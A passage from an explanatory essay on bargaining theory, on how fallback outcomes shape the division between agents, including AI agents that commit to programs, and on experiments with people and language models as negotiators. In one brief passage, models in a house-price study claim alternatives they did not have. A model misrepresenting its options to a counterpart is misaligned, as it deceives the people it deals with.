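# Fallback outcomes when agents fail to agree on a cooperation protocol

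## Cooperation protocols and what it means to fail to agree on one

Two agents can often do better by cooperating than by acting separately, and they can often cooperate in more than one way. Two countries that fish the same sea would both gain from a limit on catches, but each would prefer the limit that leaves it the larger quota. Game theorists call this a bargaining problem, because the agents share an interest in reaching some agreement but disagree about which one. The fallback outcome is what happens if they don't agree. They may carry on as before, turn on each other, or come under an arrangement made in advance for this case. The fallback matters even in negotiations that succeed, because each side judges an offer against what it would get if the talks collapsed.

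### Commitment and program games

The usual starting point is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) uses a version in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore does better by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry describes the game as a model of familiar situations in which rational, selfish agents find it hard to cooperate for their common good.

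Mutual defection in this game is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player would gain 2 by defecting. A non-binding promise to cooperate does not help, because the player who made it still gains by breaking it. A binding but unconditional promise does not help either, because the other player's best reply is to defect. The promise has to be both binding and conditional on the other player's cooperation.

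In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) credit the economist Thomas Schelling's work of the 1950s with the idea that players can gain by binding themselves. Their everyday examples of conditional commitment include a shop's promise to match any competitor's price and a legal contract, which each party agrees to honour if the other does. But if two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem by letting a commitment depend only on the other side's commitment, not on the resulting action. Each shop's advertisement must then set a definite price for every advertisement the competitor might print.

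A program game works the same way. In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program takes the other's text as input and picks an action in the underlying situation, the base game. Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the two texts are identical and defects if they differ. When both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the program game (a "program equilibrium"), even though the players meet only once.

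For years, games in which players read each other's code were purely theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested whether language models could read code well enough to play them. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model they tested, which is now old, answered correctly about 88% of the time, even after they removed the comments and replaced class names that gave away the strategy. They also had a model write its own programs for repeated play after showing it the opponent's previous code.

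### Too many ways to cooperate

Comparing texts can support much more than mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold that player when it responds as well as it can. Tennenholtz proved that, in any game, any combination of strategies that gives every player at least its minmax payoff is the result of some program equilibrium. In the proof, all players submit the same program, which lists each player's part in the desired outcome and the harshest punishment available against each player. If all the submitted texts match, everyone plays the listed part. If one player has submitted something different, the others punish that player.

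Tennenholtz did not cover lotteries over whole outcomes, but Kalai and colleagues did for two players. In their example, each player can fight or relinquish. If one fights and the other relinquishes, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both relinquish, they get nothing. No fixed pair of actions gives both players more than 2. A coin toss over who relinquishes would give each an average of 5, but neither would trust a coin that the other tossed. Kalai and colleagues therefore use a jointly controlled lottery, a random draw that neither player can bias alone. For instance, each player might secretly pick heads or tails, with the result depending on whether the picks match.

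The theory that shows how self-interested agents can cooperate also shows that they can do so in many ways. Each of these ways is a cooperation protocol, a rule that specifies how each agent should act as long as the others follow it too. Suppose two agents, Ada and Ben, can adopt protocol X, which favours Ada, protocol Y, which favours Ben, or a lottery between the two.

| Outcome | Ada | Ben | Total |
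|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol X | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Protocol Y | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Even lottery between X and Y (average) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Status quo | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Mutual defection | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The status quo is what Ada and Ben were doing before they began to negotiate. X, Y and the lotteries between them make up the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither agent can do better without the other doing worse. Their payoffs add up to 12 at every point on the frontier, so any move along it gives one agent exactly what the other loses.

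The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that Ada and Ben get if they fail to agree, and the surplus is their total gain from agreement over that point. Both depend on what happens when they fail to agree. If they return to the status quo, the disagreement point is (4, 2), with Ada's payoff first, and the surplus is 12 − 6 = 6. If they both defect, the disagreement point is (1, 1) and the surplus is 12 − 2 = 10.

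Suppose Ada and Ben each write a program on Tennenholtz's pattern. Ada's program plays her part in X if Ben's program has the same text, and otherwise defects. Ben's does the same for Y. Two copies of Ada's program would be in equilibrium, and so would two copies of Ben's, as long as neither agent can get more than 1 against a defector. But if Ada and Ben each submit their own program, the texts differ, so both programs defect and the agents get (1, 1), although each submitted a program for cooperating.

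Julian Stastny and colleagues observed in a 2021 workshop paper, listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk, that researchers working on cooperation among artificial agents usually study environments with a single cooperative outcome that all the agents can agree on, while many real environments are bargaining problems. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes the same distinction. In a collective action problem, the agents agree on the outcome they want and need a means of reaching it together, whereas in a bargaining problem they may insist on different outcomes, and a better means of committing does not resolve that disagreement.

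Recent experiments with language models bear mostly on collective action. Emanuel Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* (2026) reports on games among six models, scored so that 0 stands for everyone defecting and 1 for the cooperative outcome. Across four social dilemmas, the models averaged 0.072 with no help, 0.695 when they could delegate their choice to a mediator, and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that attached payments to actions. Tewolde and his co-authors had proved that either device can support any outcome that all the players prefer to some equilibrium of the original game, but he cautions that a model may not select a cooperative equilibrium just because one exists. The models in these games proposed contracts and mediators and then voted for a single one. Tewolde suspects that the good results may depend on this procedure, and Ada and Ben have no voting rule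 unless they first agree on one.

### What counts as failure

Failure to agree needs a definition, because agents that have not agreed yet may still do so. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) provides one. It models two AI agents contesting a resource and divides their interaction at time T, the first moment when both know which single program the other has committed to.

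Before T, each agent can take three kinds of action. It can bind itself, fully or in part, for example by ruling out any deal that gives it less than half, or by handing its remaining decisions to a successor. It can open or close the channels through which it would learn of the other's commitments. Or it can prepare, by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit. The agents may act at different times, and neither knows for certain what the other will do.

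After T, the programs bargain. Each credibly reports a demand and a policy for what it will do if bargaining fails. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If the agents lock in incompatible demands, say 50% for one and 70% for the other, bargaining has failed and each follows its reported policy. DiGiovanni calls the actions in that policy outside options. Economists often reserve that term for what a party can get by leaving a negotiation for good, but here it covers anything from leaving the resource alone to starting a conflict.

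Under this definition, failure is final, so a pause in the talks or a rejected first offer does not count. The fallback outcome is whatever Ada's and Ben's policies produce together. If Ada intends to return to the status quo while Ben intends to defect, the result may be neither (4, 2) nor (1, 1).

DiGiovanni keeps the model simple by assuming that every commitment is fully credible, that neither agent has private information, and that only two agents interact at a time, which leaves out reputation. These assumptions rule out bluffing and broken promises, two common explanations for failed negotiations, so any failure to agree in the model must have another cause.

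### Why agents that can commit may still fail

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives a small example in which two people delegate the scheduling of a meeting to AI assistants. Their payoffs are (3, 1) for slot 1, (1, 3) for slot 2 and (1, 1) for slot 3. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. A stubborn program always names its owner's favourite slot. A flexible program names the other owner's favourite if the other program is stubborn, and otherwise names its own owner's favourite. Against a flexible program, a stubborn one gets its owner 3, the highest possible payoff. So if each owner thinks the other is likely enough to submit a flexible program, both submit stubborn ones and get 0.

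If these two programs are the only possibilities, "likely enough" means that the chance of facing a flexible program is above one in four. A stubborn program gets a payoff of 3 against a flexible program and 0 against a stubborn one, while a flexible program gets 0 and 1 respectively, so being stubborn has the higher expected payoff above that threshold. Both owners did the best they could given their beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong, and the rules of a program game don't guarantee correct beliefs.

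An agent could avoid a clash by checking the other agent's program before committing to its own, but DiGiovanni's later essay *Taboo "equilibrium"* explains why it might refuse to. Suppose Ada has put her program on a server that Ben can consult before he chooses his own. If he looks, he can pick a demand compatible with hers. But Ada can foresee that an agent who looks first probably means to adapt, and so will probably concede. She therefore has reason to add a clause that makes her program demand more if Ben looked before committing. If her program cannot detect that, she can watch the server herself and lock in a high demand once he has visited. Ben can foresee all this, so he may prefer to commit without looking.

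Suppose the payoffs are those in the table, and Ben expects that if he looks, Ada's program will hold out for X, leaving him with 4. If he instead commits blindly to the even lottery, he gets an average of 6 if her program accepts and the fallback payoff if it does not. With the status quo as the fallback, committing blindly is better for him on average if he thinks her program is more than 50% likely to accept. With mutual defection as the fallback, that probability must be above 60%. Ada can reason in the same way about holding out for X, and if both gamble, they fail to agree.

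If, before looking, Ben bound himself to accept nothing worse than the lottery, Ada would have no reason to read his visit as a sign of weakness. But he would have committed blindly, which is the risk that looking was supposed to remove.

Nor does it help much to build the flexibility into the program. Ben could submit one that starts with a high demand, checks whether it clashes with Ada's, and lowers it if so. Ada then has reason to make her program demand more from any program of that type. (DiGiovanni exempts renegotiation programs, which replace a failed outcome only when the other program accepts the same replacement.)

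DiGiovanni claims that the ability to make conditional commitments does not guarantee agreement, and the argument supports this claim. DiGiovanni does not say that failure is inevitable or that risking it is always rational, and does not estimate how often agents would fail. That depends on how they weigh risks and what they believe about each other, and the objections DiGiovanni considers are mostly about those beliefs.

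One objection is that rational agents will have well-calibrated beliefs. They can study each other's past behaviour and reason about each other's incentives, and theorems such as Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer's (1993) describe how rational learning leads to Nash equilibrium. DiGiovanni replies that what matters is each agent's belief about the other's strategy in this particular negotiation, and that past behaviour does not determine what that belief should be. Ben's past choices rested on beliefs that he has since revised, and he may have made them when much less was at stake, so it is unclear how Ada should extrapolate from them. This seems right for a single negotiation with high stakes and no close precedent. It is less convincing for agents that divide similar gains every week, since their past negotiations would resemble the current one.

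DiGiovanni thinks rational agents are more likely to form several clusters than to all reason alike, so an agent could accurately predict others by introspection only within its own cluster. Acausal decision theories go further, letting an agent treat its own choice as determining, or as strong evidence of, what a sufficiently similar agent will choose. If Ada and Ben were similar enough, each could make a fair demand, confident that the other was doing the same. DiGiovanni answers that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a whole decision procedure. They may still model the problem differently, notice different evidence, or take different computational shortcuts. The argument from similarity still mostly holds for near-copies of one system, but agents from different makers have less reason to rely on it.

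DiGiovanni responds to the suggestion that real agents do play Nash equilibria by saying that people routinely depart from them, even in fairly simple games. That is a fair answer, though a departure from equilibrium can as easily be unexpected generosity as a clash.

### The candidate fallbacks

When demands clash, the simplest fallback is the status quo, in which Ada and Ben go back to what they were doing before and get 4 and 2 respectively. Merely cancelling the agreement does not ensure this. In Celik and Peters's model in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, failure voids the contracts and leaves each player free to take any action in the "default game". Under unconditional defection, an agent plays the uncooperative action whatever the other does, and if both do so, they get 1 each. A threat is a fallback action that an agent chooses because the other side fears it, to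 try to get a larger share of the agreement. A default scheme is an arrangement, fixed in advance by the agents or a third party, that takes effect if negotiation fails.

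## How the fallback changes each side's share

The candidate fallbacks have different disagreement points, so Ada and Ben could reach different agreements from the same set of protocols, depending on which fallback they expect. Bargaining theory quantifies this effect.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The Nash bargaining solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash derived it in the early 1950s from the disagreement point and the payoffs available to the bargainers, whom he assumed to be fully rational and equally skilled. The survey *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) recounts that economists had long believed payoffs alone could not predict how two people would divide a gain, because the result would also depend on their bargaining skill.

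Let d1 be Ada's fallback payoff, d2 Ben's, and x the payoff that Ada gets from an agreement. Ben then gets 12 − x, and the product of their gains is

(x − d1) × (12 − x − d2).

The two gains always add up to the surplus, 12 − d1 − d2. Two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal, so each agent gains half the surplus. Ada's payoff is therefore

x = d1 + (12 − d1 − d2)/2 = 6 + (d1 − d2)/2,

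and Ben's is 6 − (d1 − d2)/2.

With the status quo as the fallback, the surplus is 6 and each agent gains 3, so they agree on a lottery that picks X three times in four, for average payoffs of (7, 5). With mutual defection as the fallback, the surplus is 10 and each gains 5, so they agree on the even lottery, for average payoffs of (6, 6). Ben gets less in the first case, even though his fallback payoff is higher there (2 instead of 1), because Ada's is higher by more (4 instead of 1).

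Each extra point on an agent's fallback payoff adds half a point to that agent's share and takes half a point from the other's. Only the difference between d1 and d2 affects the split. If the status quo payoffs were (3, 1) instead of (4, 2), Ada and Ben would still agree on (7, 5). The level of the fallback payoffs determines how much each agent would lose if they failed to agree. Each would lose 3 by falling back from (7, 5) to (4, 2), 4 by falling back to (3, 1), and 5 by falling back from (6, 6) to mutual defection. Ada gains as much from lowering Ben's fallback payoff by a point as from raising her own by a point, which makes threats attractive.

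In this example, the formula works only for shares up to 8, because no protocol gives either agent more. If Ada's fallback payoff were 7 and Ben's 2, the formula would give her 8.5, but the largest product the agents could reach would be at X, where she gets 8.

Nash defended his solution in two ways. First, he showed that it is the only rule that meets four conditions. The agreement must be efficient, and it must treat the agents alike if their positions are alike. It must also stay the same if either agent's payoffs are rescaled, or if options that the agents would not have chosen anyway are removed.

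His second defence was a game in which both players simultaneously commit to a demand. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for, and otherwise both get their fallback payoffs. This Nash demand game closely resembles the last stage of DiGiovanni's model, in which both agents have already committed to their programs. By itself, the game does little to determine which division the players reach. With (4, 2) as the fallback, every division from X to Y is an equilibrium, because an agent that asks for more makes the demands incompatible and an agent that asks for less gets less.

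Nash narrowed this down by supposing that the players are slightly unsure which demands are compatible. If Ada then demands a little more, the chance of failure rises slightly. At (6, 6) she would lose only 2 if they failed to agree, while Ben would lose 4, so she has more reason to demand more. Their incentives balance at (7, 5), where each would lose 3. As the uncertainty shrinks, the equilibria with some chance of agreement converge on the Nash solution.

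The argument works for players who have the same uncertainty and expect the same equilibrium. DiGiovanni's objection to relying on equilibrium applies here too, since agents with mismatched beliefs can both know the formula and still make incompatible demands.

The fallback matters more if Ada and Ben cannot use a lottery and must choose between X and Y. With the status quo as the fallback, Ada loses nothing by refusing Y, which gives her the 4 she already gets, but Ben would lose 2 by refusing X. The product of the gains is 4 × 2 = 8 at X and 0 × 6 = 0 at Y, so Nash's rule selects X. An older principle, proposed by the economist Frederik Zeuthen in 1930, also selects X. It compares what each agent would lose from failure with what it would gain if the other conceded, and the agent with relatively more to lose concedes. With mutual defection as the fallback, the product is 7 × 3 = 21 at both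 X and Y, and neither principle favours either option.

### Other ways to divide the surplus

The best-known alternative, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution of 1975, gives both agents the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Starting from (4, 2), Ada could gain at most 4 (by getting X) and Ben at most 6 (by getting Y). Their gains have to add up to 6, so each gets 60% of its maximum, which is 2.4 for Ada and 3.6 for Ben. They agree on (6.4, 5.6) instead of (7, 5). Starting from mutual defection, each could gain at most 7, so this rule also gives (6, 6).

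The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions often coincide. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that when two risk-neutral people divide a fixed sum of money, every well-known solution of this kind gives the same split as Nash's formula. If Ada and Ben could divide the 12 in any way they liked, Ada could get at most 10, leaving Ben his fallback payoff of 2, and Ben could get at most 8, leaving Ada her fallback payoff of 4. Each could gain at most 6 over the fallback, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would also be (7, 5). The solutions differ in the example because even Ada's favourite protocol gives Ben 4, which is more than his fallback.

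The Nash solution is also more sensitive to changes in the fallback than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If Ada's fallback payoff rises from 2 to 4 while Ben's stays at 2, her share of the agreement rises from 6 to 7 under Nash but only from 6 to 6.4 under Kalai-Smorodinsky. Her better fallback reduces the most she can still gain, which lowers her portion of the surplus under Kalai-Smorodinsky. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) finds more generally that the Nash solution reacts more strongly when one player has a bargaining advantage.

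A third rule is even more sensitive to the fallback. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, object that Nash's approach counts an agent's strength when setting the disagreement point but ignores it when dividing the surplus. In their example, two siblings have an inheritance of ten euros to divide. A legal dispute would waste seven euros and leave the stronger sibling with two and the weaker with one. The siblings can therefore agree that each gets at least that much and argue only about the other seven. A dispute over the seven would also favour the stronger sibling two to one, so they can settle another part on the same terms, and so on until nothing is left. The siblings end up with 6.67 and 3.33 euros, whereas the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both give 5.5 and 4.5.

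The same reasoning would take Ada and Ben from (4, 2) to X, at (8, 4), if every further dispute also favoured Ada two to one. That assumption is plausible if the fallback is a real contest, such as a lawsuit or a price war. It is less plausible if they return to what they were doing before, because Ada's 4 is then no evidence of who would win a fight over the rest.

All three rules give Ada more when her fallback improves from 2 to 4. In larger groups, a better fallback can reduce a member's share if agreement doesn't require everyone's consent. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017), in *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, analysed a game in which each failed round may end the negotiations and leave every player with its own fallback payoff. When agreement must be unanimous, a player's expected payoff always rises with its fallback payoff. When a majority is enough,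 the expected payoff either falls as the fallback improves or rises at first and then falls. According to a University of Nottingham summary, this is because the others must offer more to win over a member with a good fallback, so they are likely to form a majority without it.

Ada and Ben each have a veto, so this does not affect them. But a fallback of (4, 2) gives Ada 6.4, 7 or 8, depending on the rule, so she and Ben may also disagree about which rule to use.

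### Outside options and impasse payoffs

These rules take the disagreement point as given and don't specify how the agents would reach it. Ada and Ben might end up at (4, 2) because one of them walks out, an outside event ends the talks, or they keep to their old behaviour while the talks continue. The same pair of payoffs can affect the agreement differently in each case.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) analyses a game in which one agent proposes a division and the other either accepts it or makes a counterproposal. In one version, the agents want to settle because they prefer a payoff now to the same payoff later, and in the other because each refusal carries a risk that the negotiations will break down. As the pressure to settle becomes negligible, the outcome approaches a Nash bargaining solution in both versions. Which fallback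 serves as the disagreement point depends on the source of that pressure.

Suppose first that Ada and Ben get nothing while they negotiate, and that waiting one round multiplies the value of a payoff by δ, where δ is less than 1. Let p be the proposer's equilibrium payoff. An agent who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets p one round later, which is worth δp now. The current proposer therefore has to offer δp and has no reason to offer more. The proposer keeps the rest, so p = 12 − δp, which gives p = 12/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets 6.32 and the other agent 5.68. If δ is 0.99, they get 6.03 and 5.97. The advantage of going first shrinks as the agents become more patient, and the split approaches (6, 6) as δ approaches 1.

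Now suppose that either agent can leave for good after refusing an offer, and that Ada then gets 4 and Ben gets 2. These payoffs are called outside options. Ada might threaten to leave unless Ben gives her 7, but he has no reason to believe her, because she can expect about 6 if she stays and only 4 if she leaves. Patient agents therefore still settle at (6, 6).

If Ada could get 7 by leaving, her threat to leave would be credible, and Ben would offer her exactly 7 and keep 5. An outside option therefore sets a minimum for an agent's share, and here it changes the split only if it is worth more than 6. If both agents could get more than 6 by leaving, they would not agree.

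The result is different if (4, 2) is what Ada and Ben get in each period while they are still negotiating. These impasse payoffs affect the split because Ada can wait more easily on 4 a period than Ben can on 2. Patient agents divide the additional 6 evenly and agree on (7, 5). In their survey, Binmore and colleagues give the example of wage talks during a strike, where the relevant disagreement payoffs are what each side receives while the strike lasts.

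A risk of breakdown has the same effect as an impasse payoff. If patient agents fear that an outside event will end the talks and leave them at (4, 2), they also agree on (7, 5). When impatience and the risk of breakdown both matter, the disagreement point in the survey's formula is each agent's breakdown payoff multiplied by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the breakdown rate and ρ is the agent's rate of impatience. If ρ equals λ for both agents, the disagreement point is half of (4, 2), or (2, 1), and Ada gets 6.5.

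The table shows how Ada's share of the agreement depends on her own fallback payoff when Ben's is 2.

| How the fallback enters | Ada's fallback is 2 | Ada's fallback is 4 | Ada's fallback is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement point, Nash solution | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Disagreement point, Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 6 | 6.4 | 7.75 |
| Outside option, patient agents, delay pays nothing | 6 | 6 | 7 |

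If Ada and Ben carry on as before while they negotiate, the status quo is an impasse payoff and Ada benefits from it. If they have to stop what they were doing to negotiate, and can resume it only by walking out, the status quo is an outside option and Ada doesn't benefit from it. The payoffs from what DiGiovanni calls "outside options" serve as a disagreement point, because the agents make no further offers after a failure. Those payoffs therefore affect each side's share even when they are below 6.

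Whether a modest outside option changes the shares also depends on who can leave and when. *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options* (Cunyat, 1998) reviews models that vary these rules. In the game above, agents can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always has a chance to make an acceptable one. In a 1995 model by Clara Ponsatí and József Sákovics, the agent who made the offer can also leave if the other refuses it, so that agent can threaten to make each offer the last.

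A threat to leave can be credible even if leaving yields nothing. The agent who makes the threat today will face the same threat in the next round, and so may expect very little from staying. The game therefore has many equilibria, and even a worthless outside option can change the outcome. Binmore and his co-authors compare a similar case to bargaining by telephone, where a caller can hang up, rather than face to face. Software agents that can close a communication channel at will seem closer to the telephone case.

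Outside options can also change during the talks. In a model by Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel, each agent's offer improves the other's outside option and so tempts the other to leave. The agents therefore begin with non-serious offers and agree only after a delay. If they lose little enough by leaving, they may prefer to leave at once.

### How far people use a better fallback

In *An Outside Option Experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton argued that economists had often naively treated outside options as disagreement payoffs. They tested two predictions in the laboratory: the conventional one, that the split changes whenever an outside option changes, and the strategic one, that an outside option makes no difference unless a bargainer would otherwise leave. They reported that the strategic prediction performed well compared with the conventional one.

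In experiments, people respond to disagreement payoffs, but by less than the formula predicts. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain over a sum of money with a series of opponents. Both sides knew both disagreement payoffs, which varied at random between 5% and 45% of the sum. Some played the Nash demand game, while others could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

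According to the formula, an extra pound on a person's own disagreement payoff should add 50p to that person's share, and an extra pound on the opponent's should subtract 50p. Each effect was only about 20p in the demand game (40% of the prediction) and about 30p when participants could exchange offers freely (60%). Anbarci and Feltovich showed that standard models of risk aversion cannot explain the gap, but that a simple model in which people also care about each other's payoffs can.

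Their 2017 experiment tested two possible reasons for the weak response. One was that people may not feel entitled to an advantage they got by chance. The 176 participants, mostly students at the University of Aberdeen, therefore earned their disagreement payoffs. They spent five minutes converting strings of letters into numbers for 15p per string, then bargained in pairs over £10. One member of each pair had longer strings to convert, so usually had the worse fallback.

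The other possible reason was the appeal of an equal split. In about a quarter of the pairs, one person had earned more than £5 and would have lost money by agreeing to divide the £10 equally. The table gives the participants' response to the disagreement payoffs as a percentage of the predicted response.

| | Neither fallback above half the sum | One fallback above half the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Nash demand game | 27% | 70% |
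| Free exchange of offers | 67% | 82% |

Only the 82% was statistically compatible with the full predicted response. Earning the fallback seemed to make little difference, although a later experiment by Feltovich tested this directly and found a small effect. The equal split mattered much more. Exactly equal splits made up 54% of agreements in the demand game and 42% of those with free exchange when neither person had a fallback above half the sum, compared with 5% and 8% when one person did.

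Ada's fallback of 4 and Ben's of 2 are both less than half of 12, so they belong in the first column. If Ada and Ben behaved like these participants, Ada would get about 6.3 in the demand game and about 6.7 with free exchange of offers, compared with 7 under the Nash solution. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Ada a similar 6.4, but it would not explain the participants' behaviour, because they could divide the £10 in any way they liked and the two solutions coincide in that case.

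Other studies that Anbarci and Feltovich review found responses of different sizes. In a 1993 experiment with alternating offers, Lawrence Kahn and Keith Murnighan varied five features of the game, including the outside option and the risk of breakdown. Their participants responded between 48% and 88% as much as predicted, depending on the measure. In 2007 Sven Fischer and colleagues used a version of the demand game in which each player also named a lower, second demand in case the first ones clashed. Their participants responded roughly three-quarters as much as predicted.

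Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer reported in 1982 that many pairs split the money equally even when one person could have had about 80% of it without an agreement. But their participants bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of the deal, which probably made it harder to insist on more. It is well established that people with a better fallback tend to get a larger share, but how much larger depends heavily on the procedure and on whether an equal split is an easy compromise.

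The procedure also affects whether people agree. In the 2017 experiment, 80% of the pairs who could exchange offers reached an agreement, compared with 62% of those who made simultaneous demands. Every pair had something to gain from agreeing, and both members knew both fallback payoffs. Agents that commit to demands independently, as Ada and Ben do when they submit programs, are in the same position as the pairs who made simultaneous demands.

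### Language models as negotiators

Software agents may not share people's preference for equal splits. A few recent experiments measure how language models respond to their fallback outcomes, but less precisely than the experiments with people do.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the price of a house against copies of themselves. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. In the basic version, people typically settled at the midpoint of $230,000, while the models' median prices ranged from $225,000 to $228,500. Newer models have since overtaken these four.

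The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides stronger or weaker. A strong seller had other interested buyers and no need to hurry, while a weak seller was desperate to sell during a recession. When the models also had details of the house and its neighbourhood, three of the four reached the same median price whether the seller was weak or strong. The fourth, o4-mini, reached a higher price with a weak seller ($235,000) than with a strong one ($226,300).

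This result is weaker evidence against the models than it seems. The instructions changed the alternatives and the time pressure together, and described both only in words, while the seller's minimum and the buyer's maximum stayed the same. If those limits represent what each side gets without a deal, the Nash solution is $230,000 in every version, and a negotiator that ignored the stories about recessions and rival buyers would be following the theory. The theory does not explain why the models so often settled at or near one end of the range. Some models also claimed alternatives they did not have. In the basic version, o4-mini did so 7% of the time, compared with 3% for people.

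An agent should not accept less than it would get without a deal. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) reports how often language models broke this rule in negotiations among several parties. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the rate of agreements that broke the rule fell from 67.8% without step-by-step reasoning to 14.7% with reasoning. For Grok-4.1-Fast, the rate fell from 45.9% to zero, but the share of negotiations that ended in agreement also fell, from 66.5% to 41.5%. The higher agreement rate without reasoning came partly from deals that a party should have refused.

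The models in Ali's *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) voted in line with their fallbacks. Three copies of Qwen3-Next-80B each represented a group. One copy asked for a particular plan, another chose the plan to put to a vote, and the plan passed only if all three approved. Otherwise each group received its fallback payoff. Ali ran 60 games, each with two versions of the proposer, for 120 votes. All 37 plans that improved on every group's fallback passed, and the group that stood to lose vetoed each of the other 83. The setup made this result more likely, because the voters saw their own payoff from the plan next to their fallback payoff, and Ali had selected a model that passed a test of rejecting offers worse than its fallback.

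The proposers were much worse at taking the other groups' fallbacks into account. In one game the fallback payoffs were 41, 42 and 42, and the second group asked for a plan that paid 51, 58 and 60. The proposer, who represented the first group, instead proposed a plan that paid 77, 33 and 71. The second group vetoed it, so the proposer's group got 41 when it could have had 51.

Proposers who saw only the payoffs and a reminder that the plan needed three votes offered a plan that benefited everyone in 6 of the 60 games. When they also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, they did so in 31 games. Two of the four plans in each game benefited everyone, so picking at random would have produced such a plan in about 30.

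## Going back to the status quo

The "status quo" can refer to several starting points, which lead to different agreements. Even when it is clear what the agents did before the talks, failing to agree can leave them unwilling to go back to it.

### Four baselines

Suppose Ada and Ben fish the same lake. They trade a little and have an unspoken understanding to stay out of each other's waters, and Ada uses a boat she once took from Ben. Before the talks, these conditions together gave them payoffs of (4, 2).

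In a second possible baseline, Ada and Ben stop trading and have no other dealings, and Ada keeps the boat. If the trade was worth 2 to Ada and 1 to Ben, this leaves them with (2, 1).

A third baseline is what each agent would now do if it acted alone, in its own interest and without any understanding with the other. The "default game" in Celik and Peters's model is an example. If each agent's best reply to being raided is to raid the other's waters, acting alone can lead to mutual defection, at (1, 1). If each agent's old behaviour was already its best reply to the other's, they could instead return to (4, 2).

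The fourth fallback is what each agent could have without having wronged the other. Ada gives back the boat, and they trade as before. If the boat is worth 1 to Ada and 2 to Ben, their payoffs are (3, 4).

| Baseline | Disagreement point | Surplus | Agreement under the Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they did before the talks | (4, 2) | 6 | (7, 5) |
| No dealings at all | (2, 1) | 9 | (6.5, 5.5) |
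| Each acting alone now | (1, 1) | 10 | (6, 6) |
| Neither having wronged the other | (3, 4) | 5 | (5.5, 6.5) |

Ada therefore does best if they measure their gains from the situation before the talks, and Ben does best if they measure from what the situation would be if she had never taken the boat. To predict the agreement, we need the baseline that would actually result if the talks failed. Unless somebody would make Ada return the boat, (3, 4) is not a prediction, though it may still be the right standard for judging whether an agreement is fair.

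### Why a refusal can change the status quo

Ada and Ben will go back to their old behaviour only if both still want to. That depends partly on what each believes about the other, and a refusal can change those beliefs. Suppose Ben turns down a plan for shared patrols because he cannot afford his half. Ada may conclude that he cannot guard his waters either, and both may then defect, ending the understanding that kept them at (4, 2).

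Cramton and Palfrey (1990) analysed this effect in *Ratifiable Mechanisms*. In their model, an outsider with no private information proposes an arrangement, and the players vote on it simultaneously. If they all accept, the arrangement binds them. If anyone vetoes it, they play a "status quo game", in which each player chooses its actions given what the veto has revealed.

In their main example, two firms consider forming a cartel. Each knows its own unit cost, but knows only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The price is 1 minus their total output. If they compete, each sets its output without seeing the other's. In the cartel, both report their costs, and only the lower-cost firm produces, at the monopoly level. They divide the revenue so that neither has a reason to lie.

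If firms learned nothing from a veto, every firm would vote for the cartel. Even the firm with the least to gain, whose cost is 0.22, would expect a profit of 0.100 in the cartel and 0.093 from competing. But low-cost firms gain little from the cartel and high-cost firms gain a lot, so a firm that votes against it probably has a low cost. The other firm then expects a low-cost rival to produce a lot, and cuts its own output. This raises the profit of the firm that cast the veto.

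Cramton and Palfrey looked for a range of costs that makes this inference consistent. Firms within the range must prefer to veto when the other side infers that their cost is in it, and firms outside the range must prefer the cartel. The only such range runs from 0 to 0.444. Working through the model gives these expected profits:

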